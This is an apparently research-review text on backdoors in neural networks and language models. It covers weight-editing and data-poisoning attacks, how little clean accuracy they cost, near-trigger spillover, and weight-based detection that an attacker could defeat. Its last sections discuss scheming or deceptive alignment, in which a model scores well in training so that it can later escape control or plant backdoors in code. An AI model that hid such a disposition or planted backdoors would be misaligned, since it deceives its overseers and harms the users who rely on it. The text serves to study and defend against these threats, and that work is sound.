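| Llama-2-7B | 15.38% | 14.76% | 15.61% | 16.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.55% | 21.56% | 22.86% | 20.45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.95% | 23.81% | 20.57% | 18.29% |

Jiang and colleagues describe the compliance rates without the trigger after DualEdit as low and comparable to those of the unedited models. On one of the three sets of harmful requests, however, all three edits lowered the two newer models' compliance by 7 to 13 points. Users might welcome more refusals of harmful requests, but this is still a sizeable change in behaviour. On another set, the rates rose slightly in most cases, so the effect depends on the requests.

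### What general benchmarks miss

Chen, Huang and colleagues (*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, 2024) tested whether a single harmful edit leaves a model's general abilities intact. Each edit inserted a false statement or a biased sentence, with no trigger. After each edit, they tested Llama3-8b on two sets of factual questions, school mathematics, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and they averaged the results over five edits.

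The largest change from a harmful edit was on BoolQ, where accuracy fell from 62.40% to 61.12% after ROME inserted a false statement, with a standard deviation of 0.89 points. Ordinary use of ROME to correct a false belief lowered accuracy further, to 59.92%.

Two of the four tests were not very sensitive. Llama3-8b answered the BoolQ questions without their usual passages and got 62.40% right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 99.60% on the mathematics problems, but Jiang and colleagues measured 74.37% on the same benchmark for the newer Llama-3.1-8B, so Chen and colleagues probably used a much easier version of the test or much more lenient scoring.

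Chen and colleagues did find a side effect in their other experiment, which used questions about people where the unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information, such as whether a man or a woman is the secretary. Using ROME to insert one biased sentence about gender made the model's answers more biased about gender, and also about race, religion and sexual orientation. They show the increases only in a chart, as averages over five inserted sentences for each kind of bias. None of the four ability tests would have detected the added bias.

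An average over five edits can also miss rare failures. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) used ROME to edit single facts from CounterFact, each in a fresh copy of the original model, and measured the perplexity of the edited models. A perplexity of 1,000 means a model is as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 1,000 tokens. In all three models tested, some single edits pushed perplexity above 1,000, and the worst of the edited models were also severely damaged on ordinary tasks. If one edit in a hundred caused such a failure, five randomly chosen edits would all look harmless about 95% of the time.

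ROME's formula allows such failures in principle. In the earlier example with two-number keys, where ordinary text mostly uses the first number, the edit for the key (1, 1) disturbed ordinary text by 0.99. The disturbance would be 3.85 for the key (1, 0.5) and 100 for (1, 0). When a key closely resembles those of ordinary text, the formula still makes the edit, however much it disturbs that text. This may not be why the models collapsed, but it shows that a clean term doesn't put a limit on the damage when the edit is required to succeed.

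### Why small edits add up

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* also covers sequences of edits, where each edit is applied to the already edited model. Earlier results for ROME on GPT-J suggest that such sequences damage a model more than single edits do.

The two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose one edit raises the output for the key (1, 1) by 1, and a second edit then raises the output for (1, 0.5) by 1 from its current level. The first changes the weights by about (0.010, 0.990) and the second by about (0.038, 1.923). Separately, they disturb ordinary text by 0.99 and 3.85, a total of 4.84. Together they disturb it by 8.72, because both edits push the little-used second weight in the same direction and the disturbance grows with the square of the total change.

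The second edit also raises the output for (1, 1) by 1.96, so the first fact's output is 2.96 instead of 1. The covariance matrix comes from ordinary text and doesn't include the first edit, so the formula doesn't protect that edit.

The disturbance grows faster when the edits change the layer's outputs in similar directions. A hundred edits that each cause a disturbance of 0.99 would cause a total of 99 if their effects on the outputs were unrelated, but 9,900 if they were all aligned. Real edits probably fall in between, and the covariance matrix tends to steer them all towards the same little-used directions.

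An attacker who plants one backdoor needs only a few edits and avoids most of these side effects. Anyone who makes many corrections to a model is affected more, including a user who unknowingly starts with a model that an attacker has already edited.

### Edits made by language models

In November 2026, two groups tested whether a language model could plant a backdoor by editing another model's weights. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave the language model the target model's weights and a written description of the desired behaviour. It had no task examples and could not run the target model or compute gradients. The edit therefore used no clean data, and the written description replaced the clean term.

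The target models were a small digit classifier, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 photographs, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that sorted news stories into four topics. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting models on poisoned data. For the two image tasks, they poisoned 5% of the training images. The table gives clean accuracy for edits by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the most successful of the five editors they tested.

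| Target model | Before | After the edit | After ordinary poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 94.99% | 94.99% | 95.19% |
| ResNet-18, photographs | 91.96% | 90.53% | 90.67% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, all weights fine-tuned on news | 94.79% | 94.50% | 94.02% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned with a small added set of weights | 95.35% | 95.16% | 94.86% |

The edits had attack success rates of 100% on all four models. Ordinary poisoning also reached 100% on the language models and 99.82% on the digits, but only 94.58% on the photographs. The edited ResNet-18 lost 1.43 points of clean accuracy, against 1.29 for poisoning, so the edit planted a stronger backdoor with about the same loss. On the language models, the edits lost 0.48 and 0.30 points less than poisoning, or about 36 and 23 of the 7,600 test articles. The digit edit changed only six weights and lost no accuracy at the reported precision,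 probably because its trigger is a white patch in a corner that handwritten digits usually leave blank.

These results are less reliable than the attack success rates suggest. Wang and colleagues report one edited model per case and don't have complete records of the editing attempts. The figures therefore describe the reported models and are weak evidence of the side effects a new attempt would have.

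Weaker editors did far more damage. The next table shows results for all five editors on the ResNet-18, whose original accuracy was 91.96%. The backdoor's target label was "airplane", and the original model mislabeled 1.11% of clean photographs of other things as airplanes.

| Editor | Clean accuracy | Clean cost (points) | Other clean photographs called airplanes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
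| GPT-6 Astra | 90.53% | 1.43 | 1.76% | 100% |
| Kimi-V3 | 85.83% | 6.13 | 4.71% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.54% | 8.42 | 2.03% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.47% | 22.49 | 24.41% | 100% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 91.60% | 0.36 | 1.08% | 1.29% |

Of the four successful editors, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed the fewest weights (29,769, against Astra's 83,407), but its edit reduced accuracy the most, by 22.5 points. Nine tenths of the test photographs are not airplanes, so the increase in photographs wrongly labelled as airplanes could account for up to 21 of those points. The edit had largely made the model favour the airplane label with or without the trigger. On the news task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-V3 lowered clean accuracy to 75.52% and 80.73%, respectively, without planting a working backdoor.

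This seems to contradict Zhang, Ren and colleagues, who preserved accuracy better by changing only 500 or 1,000 weights. But they used the full training data to choose which weights to keep changing. A small edit made without clean data can easily change weights that the main task needs.

### Spillover onto inputs that nearly match the trigger

A backdoor can also misfire on inputs that contain something similar to the trigger but not the trigger itself. These inputs are clean, so any misfire counts as a loss of clean performance. Ordinary test sets hardly ever contain them. If one test review in 10,000 included a near match and the backdoor raised the error rate on those reviews by 50 percentage points, clean accuracy would fall by only 0.005 points.

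The clean terms of the earlier attacks don't prevent this, because they protect only the kinds of input that went into them. In the two-number example, the ROME update for the key (1, 1) changes the output for an ordinary key of (1, 0) by 0.01, but a near match with the key (1, 0.9) gets 0.90 of the backdoor's full effect. Keeping the output for (1, 0.9) unchanged would require a weight change of (−9, 10), which disturbs ordinary text by 8,200 instead of 0.99. Real layers have thousands of numbers per key, so an edit can usually separate the trigger from near matches with less disturbance, but the editor has to know that separating them matters.

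Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this spillover in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*. A DeepSeek model edited three small open language models so that the trigger would make them call positive reviews negative. Unlike the editors in the other experiment, it had several hundred labelled reviews and could run the edited model and revise its work. They ran 18 sessions, nine with film reviews from IMDb and nine with business reviews from Yelp. They then tested each model on about 4,000 new reviews from each site, with the trigger, without it, and with each of four strings that nearly matched it. Their spillover score is the largest rise in error that any of the four strings caused, counting positive and negative reviews separately.

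First attempts spilled over badly, by 24.7 to 54.5 points on average depending on the model, even though the backdoor already worked on 67% to 90% of triggered reviews. After an average of 3.8 versions per session, the results were:

| Measure (mean of 18 sessions) | Reviews from the same site | Reviews from the other site |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.21% | 97.55% |
| Change in clean accuracy (points) | +0.29 | +0.22 |
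| Spillover (points) | 3.67 | 6.49 |

The backdoors did not lower clean accuracy, and scores on general benchmarks changed little. The average over seven multiple-choice tests rose by 0.07 points, while accuracy on 512 mathematics problems fell by 0.91 points, or 1.69 when the answer also had to be in the required format. These averages include one session that lost 6.25 points on mathematics, in which the edit made an unusually large change to the weights.

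Spillover depended heavily on which reviews were used to make the edit. Edits made with IMDb reviews, which are longer and more varied, spilled over by 0.70 to 4.66 points on Yelp, while edits made with Yelp reviews spilled over by 8.75 to 10.50 points on IMDb. This is the earlier problem of unrepresentative clean data, but ordinary clean accuracy no longer reveals it.

Net accuracy can also stay nearly the same while a model's answers change on reviews with no trigger-like string. On unseen clean reviews, the edited Llama-3.2-1B models' error rate rose by 0.73 points on positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points on negative ones. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, although about 46 of some 4,100 answers had changed. Instance-wise consistency, a measure introduced by Zhang, Ren and colleagues, would have detected these changes.

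It is unclear whether weight edits spill over more than ordinary poisoning does. Liu and colleagues did not run the same tests on a poisoned baseline or an earlier editing attack. Their survey of earlier work lists BadEdit and MEGen among the attacks with results on clean inputs but none on near matches, so the reported side effects of those attacks don't include spillover.

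## Ordinary poisoning with plentiful clean data (2023–2026)

When an attacker gets poisoned text into the training data of a large language model, the developer also trains on billions of tokens of clean text, so the developer's own loss acts as the clean term. By contrast, Li and colleagues gave their attacker 15 examples, and the language models that Wang, Lu and Li tested as editors had no clean data.

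*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker changes only the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker also changes the training procedure. Only a model poisoner can add a term to the training objective that preserves clean behaviour. If data poisoning barely reduces clean performance, there is little loss for such a term to prevent.

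### A few hundred poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested data poisoning during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of general text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. At every model size, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of text. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

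The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

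The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. A hundred documents were not enough for any model, but 250 planted the backdoor in models of every size, with a rise of more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The test of clean behaviour in these models was narrow, measuring only the perplexity of continuations without the trigger. In charts that Anthropic published with the study, this perplexity stayed flat and low throughout training, at roughly 25 to 50 for the smallest model and under about 30 for the two largest. All 72 models were trained on some poisoned documents, but those with only 100 never acquired the backdoor, and their ordinary continuations looked much the same. The backdoor evidently didn't make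 ordinary text incoherent, but this measure would not detect a loss of a point or two on a benchmark.

### How much a small poisoned share can cost

Ordinary poisoning trains on clean and poisoned text together, which suggests that any such damage was tiny. If training finds the weights with the lowest total loss, that total can't be higher than an unpoisoned model's on the same data, so the clean loss can rise by at most p/(1 − p) times the fall in the backdoor loss, where p is the poisoned share. That factor is about 1/620,000 for the 13-billion-weight model, so even if learning the backdoor cut the loss on poisoned text by 10 units per token, the average loss on clean text could rise by at most 0.000016 per token.

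This bound is only a guide, because real training stops short of the minimum. It also limits only the average rise in loss over all the clean text. If the whole rise fell on one kind of text that made up a ten-thousandth of the data, the loss on that text could rise by 0.16. The bound is still the strongest argument that explicit optimization is often unnecessary. A separate clean term can help when the poisoned share is large or when the clean data are unrepresentative, as in the earlier two-weight example, but a pretraining poisoner has neither problem.

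### Clean behaviour near the trigger

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a halfway checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Here they defined clean accuracy as the share of continuations without the trigger that didn't switch language, so it reflects misfires but not the quality of the continuations. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts containing a string similar to the trigger. Neither measure fell in the poisoned models they checked. This is a good result for ordinary poisoning compared with the first attempts at weight editing by Liu, Xu and colleagues, which also strongly affected behaviour on near matches. However,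 the two studies used different models and behaviours.

The third experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For every triggered request with a harmful answer, the data contained an untriggered one with a refusal. Attack success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Clean and near-trigger accuracy stayed high. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned model performed similarly to a model fine-tuned without the poisoned data, a control that the comparison with BadEdit lacked.

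Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly weakened the backdoor.

### Five ways to plant the same bias

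Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, study an attacker who builds the model and can therefore poison as much of the data as they like. The aim is to make Llama-2-7b-chat write positively or negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Das and colleagues compared five methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on biased answers derived from the model itself, with a separate loss on clean examples that has a weight of 1.
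- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer a biased answer to its original one.
- Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) trains on biased answers written by GPT-4.
- The Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA) requires several trigger words at once.
- EmbedX first optimizes an embedding that sets off the behaviour, then adjusts the embeddings of real words to match it.

Another language model scored the answers for negativity from 0 to 1. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, measured clean performance. The table shows the results of trying to make the model more negative, averaged over the three topics, with 5% and 100% of the training examples poisoned.

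| Method | Negativity, 5% poisoned | MMLU, 5% poisoned | Negativity, 100% poisoned | MMLU, 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.13 | 46% | 0.13 | 46% |
| VPI | 0.40 | 46% | 0.39 | 46% |
| SFT | 0.13 | 44% | 0.42 | 42% |
| CBA | 0.12 | 44% | 0.33 | 44% |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 45% | 0.22 | 42% |
| DPO | 0.33 | 34% | 0.34 | 31% |

At 5%, neither SFT nor CBA planted a backdoor, since the model was no more negative than before, but both still lowered its MMLU score by about two points. At 100%, both backdoors worked, and the score fell by about four points with SFT and still only two with CBA. Much of the drop in MMLU that seems to come from the backdoor is therefore probably due to fine-tuning itself.

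DPO did by far the worst, although its loss compares the trained model with the original. The paper describes preference pairs only for prompts on the chosen topic, so this comparison probably does little to preserve answers to other questions.

Das and colleagues also conclude that SFT and DPO improved the model's general ability. They infer this from its scores after they applied CleanGen, a defence that replaces suspicious tokens in a model's answers with tokens from a clean reference model, here the original. With CleanGen, SFT models scored 46% to 48% and DPO models 44% to 47%, compared with 46% for the original. They argue that any score above 46% must come from tokens that CleanGen left alone, so the backdoored model itself must have improved. They suggest that SFT and DPO may have reinforced abilities the model already had, because both trained on its own answers. They also point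 out that CROW, a defence that retrains the model, lowered MMLU scores most for SFT and DPO, as one would expect if the backdoor and the improvement shared weights.

The direct measurements don't support this. Before any defence, no SFT or DPO model matched the original model's 46%. The scores after CleanGen are for two models working together, and they exceed the original's by one or two points, with no repeated runs.

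### What a fair comparison needs

Fendley and colleagues note that few measures of poisoning are standard across tasks. The results in this and earlier sections suggest five conditions for comparing ordinary poisoning with an optimized attack. Das and colleagues rank VPI best and DPO worst at preserving clean performance, but their ranking meets only some of these conditions.

The attacks being compared should succeed about equally often. VPI and SFT don't at 5% poisoning, where only VPI changed the model's opinions. At 100% poisoning, their negativity scores are close, and VPI still leads by about four points on MMLU. The simplest way to get a match is to run ordinary poisoning at several poisoning rates and compare the attacks where their success rates are equal.

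Both attackers should also have the same clean data and equally good training data. VPI's training data came from GPT-4, a more capable model than Llama-2, and Das and colleagues credit this data for VPI's high scores. VPI's four-point lead over SFT may therefore not be due to its training method.

Each attack also needs several runs with different random seeds. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, and each attack has n runs, the difference between the two attacks' average accuracies has a standard error of s × √(2/n). For a difference of 0.3 points to be twice its standard error, each attack needs four runs if s is 0.2 and 72 if s is 0.9, the two values estimated earlier for common image classifiers. Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations but spread them over many settings and report one figure for each. For negative answers about Joe Biden, DPO's MMLU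 score was 21%, 23%, 41% and 19% at the four poisoned shares they tried, so a single run of that method is weak evidence.

Evaluations should include tasks other than the target, as the BadEdit comparison did. Fendley and colleagues define clean performance as average performance on the poisoned task, though they allow for several such metrics. Das and colleagues test general knowledge with MMLU but report no results on neighbouring topics, such as other politicians or companies, where a planted bias would be most likely to spread.

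Researchers should compare the two models' answers one by one, because models with equal accuracy can still answer individual questions differently. Das and colleagues report only averages, so the model's answers may have changed even though VPI scored 46% in all 48 of its settings.

Souly and colleagues came closer to these conditions in their fine-tuning experiments. They ran each setting five times, used an unpoisoned fine-tune as a control, and tested near matches as well as general benchmarks, but they had no optimized attack for comparison.

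### Traces that accuracy doesn't show

A backdoor that does not reduce clean accuracy can still leave evidence in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for such evidence in small language models that answer questions about capital cities. The user suggests an answer, and the model should give the correct one regardless. The backdoor makes the model agree with the suggestion, right or wrong, when a short phrase precedes the question.

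Khilar developed the method on a set of models that included 17 backdoored ones. All 17 followed the wrong suggestion when the trigger was present. They averaged 87% on clean questions, and Khilar gives about 88% as normal for these models, a difference of about one question on the 96-question test. After one more epoch of fine-tuning on clean data, clean accuracy was 87% and attack success was 99%. The clean training that weakened the language-switching backdoor was pretraining of a much larger model, so the results don't conflict. A user who checked accuracy, or who briefly retrained the model as a precaution, would have found nothing wrong.

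Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted model from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary:

score of a token = average length of (weight change × the token's representation)

The average is over the matrices that read a token's representation in one of the early layers. These raw scores are nearly useless by themselves, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its usual score among several clean fine-tuned models:

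standardized score = (score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose a common word scores 5.0 against an average of 4.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardized score is 0.2. A trigger word that scores 3.0 against an average of 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a standardized score of 10, so it stands out even though its raw score is lower.

After finalizing the method, Khilar applied it to 14 other ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the top-ranked word or word fragment was part of the trigger phrase. This is strong evidence that the method works on models of that kind, and it fits the two-weight example. Changing a weight that clean inputs barely depend on hardly affects the clean loss, but someone comparing the weights can still see the change.

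The trace is not the backdoor itself, since attack success was still 97% after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values. The method needs the original base model and a handful of clean fine-tuned models. An attacker who knows the formula can defeat it without losing clean accuracy, so finding no trace doesn't show that a model is clean. Khilar tested one synthetic task and no model above half a billion weights, and reports that an earlier detector that also uses only weights worked perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but not much better than chance at 7 billion.

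## What planted backdoors imply about scheming in trained models (2019–2024)

Someone planted every backdoor described so far, by poisoning data, changing a loss or editing weights. Some AI safety researchers worry that a model could develop similar hidden behaviour without an attacker, behaving well during training because it has aims it can only pursue afterwards. Backdoor experiments don't recreate that situation, but they do measure how much a hidden behaviour reduces a model's performance on ordinary inputs. One of the main arguments against expecting such models depends on the size of that reduction.

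### What scheming is

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described scheming, which it called deceptive alignment. It considers a trained model that searches for actions that serve an objective different from the one training rewards. Suppose the model understands that training will change it if it scores badly, and it cares about outcomes beyond the next change to its weights. It can then serve its own objective best by scoring well for now.

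In their example, a robot runs five times on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change the robot only after the first and second runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training doesn't change it, and it can go to B on the remaining three.

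Hubinger and colleagues name three conditions for deceptive alignment: the model must have an objective that extends beyond updates to its weights, have some idea of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. None of the backdoored models in the earlier sections needed to meet these conditions. A traffic-sign classifier has no objective concerning its own future, so it is evidence about deceptive alignment only by analogy.

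Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "scheming" more narrowly, for models that perform well in training specifically to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. Other writers treat the two terms as synonyms, and the argument about cost applies to both. Carlsmith's subjective probability of scheming is about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods.

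### The cost argument

A scheming model has to do the task and also keep track of when to stop cooperating. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if total computation is fixed, this leaves less for the task, so the model's plans may be worse than those of a model with the right objective. Training rewards performance, so it should favour the non-scheming model.

Carlsmith divides the extra work into three parts:

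- The model has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term aim.
- It has to check whether the time has come to escape human control, without falling for tests that imitate such an opportunity.
- It may also try to undermine human control in the meantime, for example by inserting backdoors into code it writes, and then it has to avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a scheming network would use just to conclude that it should score well. If the network carries out about 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and takes ten of them to reach that conclusion, it uses about 0.1% of its sequential computation before it starts on the task. Scheming could also save weights, because many different aims would motivate it and training could settle on one that is simple to represent. He estimates that this would save at most a millionth of the weights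 in a model with a trillion of them. On these estimates, the share of computation used is at least a thousand times the share of weights saved, but the two are different resources, and nobody knows how much either share affects performance.

Carlsmith notes that the people most worried about scheming expect the extra reasoning that scheming requires to be easy for a capable model. A model might also do some of this reasoning in parallel with the task, or store the conclusion instead of deriving it every time. Hubinger and colleagues add that spotting opportunities to defect, or switch to the model's own objective, could take little effort compared with a hard task. They also say that gradient descent might get stuck at a scheming model even if a better one exists, because no series of small improvements leads from one to the other.

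Carlsmith also doubts whether training is sensitive enough for a difference of 0.1% to matter. He calls training's tolerance for less than the best performance "slack", and thinks that other factors, such as how early the developers stop training, could easily outweigh small differences in resource use. His best guess is that scheming uses more resources than it saves, but he doesn't find the argument very strong.

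Backdoor experiments make a comparison close to the one this argument depends on. The backdoored network usually has the same number of weights and layers as the clean one, so any capacity it uses for the trigger is unavailable for the main task. The resulting drop in accuracy on clean inputs measures the effect on main-task performance.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A planted backdoor could support the claim that a model can have a hidden disposition with little loss of main-task accuracy, that gradient descent can find one, or that ordinary training would produce one without anyone intending it. A hidden disposition is a tendency that shows only under conditions that ordinary inputs don't meet. The table shows how far some of the earlier results support these claims.

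| Result | What produced the backdoor | Clean cost | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-J | A formula for editing weights | 0.10 points on unrelated questions | Cheap dispositions exist |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, ImageNet from scratch | Gradient descent with a backdoor loss | None at the reported precision | They exist, and gradient descent can reach them when rewarded |
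| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion weights | Ordinary pretraining on data with 250 poisoned documents | No visible effect on ordinary text | They exist, and gradient descent can reach them when rewarded |

There is strong evidence that a model can have a hidden disposition with little loss of main-task accuracy, at least when the disposition is simple. Attackers search for backdoors with this property, but the search doesn't bias the result, because a single example is enough to prove that such dispositions exist. For the same reason, an attack that greatly reduces accuracy shows only that one method failed to find a less damaging backdoor. The responses in these experiments were simple, such as a fixed label, a particular word, gibberish or a switch of language, so the results don't show that a more elaborate hidden behaviour would reduce accuracy as little.

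Backdoors made by editing weights directly don't show whether gradient descent could arrive at the same weights, since a formula or a person chose them. Poisoned training is better evidence, and ordinary poisoning is the best, because its loss has no special term to preserve clean accuracy. When the clean data were plentiful and representative, ordinary poisoning lost almost as little clean accuracy as the optimized attacks. Gradient descent therefore seems to find versions of a rewarded behaviour that barely reduce clean accuracy, even without a special loss term.

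However, the triggered examples gave gradient descent a slope to follow, because a network that responded slightly more strongly to the trigger had a slightly lower loss. Carlsmith doubts that scheming offers such a slope. He imagines a model that has learned to satisfy its curiosity within an episode, roughly the stretch of time over which training rewards the model for the effects of its actions. Long-term curiosity might improve the model's performance in training by motivating it to score well. But making the curiosity last slightly longer may not change the model's behaviour at all, since the curiosity would still be too short-term to give the model a reason to avoid modification. He compares this with trying to turn a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by making tiny changes to his synapses.

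He doesn't consider this decisive, because people have poor intuitions about which paths exist in a space with billions of dimensions, and similar intuitions once led people to think that eyes could not evolve. A long-term aim might also arise by chance among many others, and gradient descent could then strengthen it because the aim already improved performance a little.

The attacks provide almost no evidence that ordinary training would produce a hidden disposition on its own. The attacker's objective includes a loss term that rewards the response to a trigger, and ordinary training has no such term. In the earlier two-weight example, a model at the lowest clean loss would stay there. Noise can move the weights where the loss is flat, but random movement is unlikely to produce a particular response to a particular trigger.

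Ordinary training can favour a hidden disposition only if the disposition itself earns reward. A backdoor contributes nothing to clean accuracy, but a schemer does well on the task because of its hidden aim, so training could reinforce the aim along with the performance. Carlsmith sees two main ways this could start. The model could acquire a long-term aim early on and later realize that good scores serve it, or training could create the aim because it improves the scores.

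Carlsmith's main reason for taking scheming seriously is a counting argument. A very wide range of aims would lead a model to score well for the sake of power, while the aims that lead directly to good scores are much more specific. He adds that such an argument can fail if it ignores how strongly training selects between models. If scheming makes a model perform noticeably worse, training may select against it even though more aims lead to it. Before a model understands that it is in training, developers can also offer it a choice between reward now and more of what it values later, and penalize the second choice.

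Carlsmith points out that researchers may be able to induce parts of scheming in a model, but that this leaves open how often those parts would arise naturally. Backdoor attacks reach the second step of his four-step scale, on which a model is first merely capable of a bad behaviour, then shows it when researchers induce it, then after normal training, and finally after training meant to prevent it.

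### Why a cheap disposition is slow to disappear

The low clean cost of backdoors weakens the argument that training would remove a disposition once it was there. The two-weight example, with its curvatures of 100 and 1, shows why. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step of clean training changes a weight's offset (its distance from its best value) as follows:

new offset = (1 − 0.01 × curvature) × old offset

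With a curvature of 1, each step keeps 99% of the offset, so 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 steps. With a curvature of 100, the first step removes the whole offset. The table adds a third weight with a curvature of 0.01.

| Curvature | Rise in clean loss from an offset of 1 | Offset left after 100 steps | Steps needed to halve the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 69 |
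| 0.01 | 0.005 | 99% | about 6,900 |

The curvature of the clean loss determines both how much the offset raises that loss and how quickly clean training removes the offset. A disposition that raises the loss a hundredth as much lasts about a hundred times as long. If the curvature is zero, meaning the model's outputs on clean inputs don't depend on the weight, clean training would never remove the offset.

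An attacker who minimizes harm to main-task performance therefore gets a more durable backdoor without trying to. In the example, the backdoor that does the least harm puts 99% of the change on the weight with a curvature of 1, and it retains 36% of its strength after 100 training steps on clean data. The backdoor with the shortest change, which splits the total equally between the weights, retains 18%. Neurotoxin, an attack on federated learning, applied the same principle by avoiding the weights that honest participants changed most.

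Hubinger and colleagues similarly conclude that once a deceptive model concentrates fully on scoring well, its real objective hardly affects its outputs, so training puts little pressure on that objective and leaves it more or less fixed. But Carlsmith argues that if many aims would produce the same good behaviour, training could change one into another, and a model that expected this would have less reason to scheme.

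A small measured drop in main-task performance is not enough to show that a disposition would survive training, though. An offset of 0.1 in the weight with a curvature of 1 raises the clean loss by only 0.005, which a benchmark with a few thousand questions would probably miss. Training still halves the offset every 69 steps. Over a long run, gradient descent can respond to increases in loss much smaller than researchers can measure, provided they appear consistently in the gradients and noise doesn't swamp them.

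Real networks also differ from the example in that Adam's rescaled steps can speed up movement in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and developers often add a penalty on large weights, which acts even on weights that clean inputs don't use. In existing measurements, clean training weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor only gradually and hardly affected Khilar's backdoors. Neither result shows how clean training would affect a disposition that uses computation on every input.

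### Backdoor detection as a game

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied the analogy between backdoors and scheming mathematically. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) compare a fully cooperative model to the original function and a scheming model to the backdoored one. The trigger corresponds to an input on which the scheming model stops cooperating, for instance because the input contains a clue that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that this treats the training process as an adversary, even though nobody is trying to plant a backdoor.

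Their game has an attacker and a defender, and it uses functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses how likely each input is and picks an original function from a given class.
2. Chance draws a trigger from those inputs.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must answer the trigger differently from the original, and the two functions may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs.
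4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to tell which.

The defender sees a complete description of the function and can draw more inputs along with the function's answers to them. Clean accuracy can't fall by more than ε, because ε limits how many answers can change, including changes that cancel out in an average.

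The trigger has to be random because otherwise the defender may have no way to tell which function is backdoored. If two functions disagree on one input, either could be the original. Christiano and colleagues give the example of functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the function that returns 1 on the trigger and replace it with one that returns 1 on a different input. The backdoored function would then look just like an ordinary one, since it would also return 1 on exactly one input.

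#### A defender with unlimited computing time

Christiano and colleagues show that a defender with unlimited computing time almost always wins if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class, the measure of variety discussed earlier in connection with sparse weight changes. Otherwise the attacker can do better, and when the product of ε and the VC dimension is large enough, the defender can only guess.

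The defender learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers and uses it to predict the answer on the given input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples, takes a majority vote, and reports a backdoor if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. The method works because a small sample seldom contains any input on which the suspect function differs from the original, backdoor-free function, so the new function resembles the original.

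Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. In the proof, the defender learns from about 200,000 answers at a time, and the probability of a wrong verdict is at most about 1.5%. If ε is one in 10,000, the defender can use only about 2,000 answers at a time, and the proof no longer guarantees anything better than guessing.

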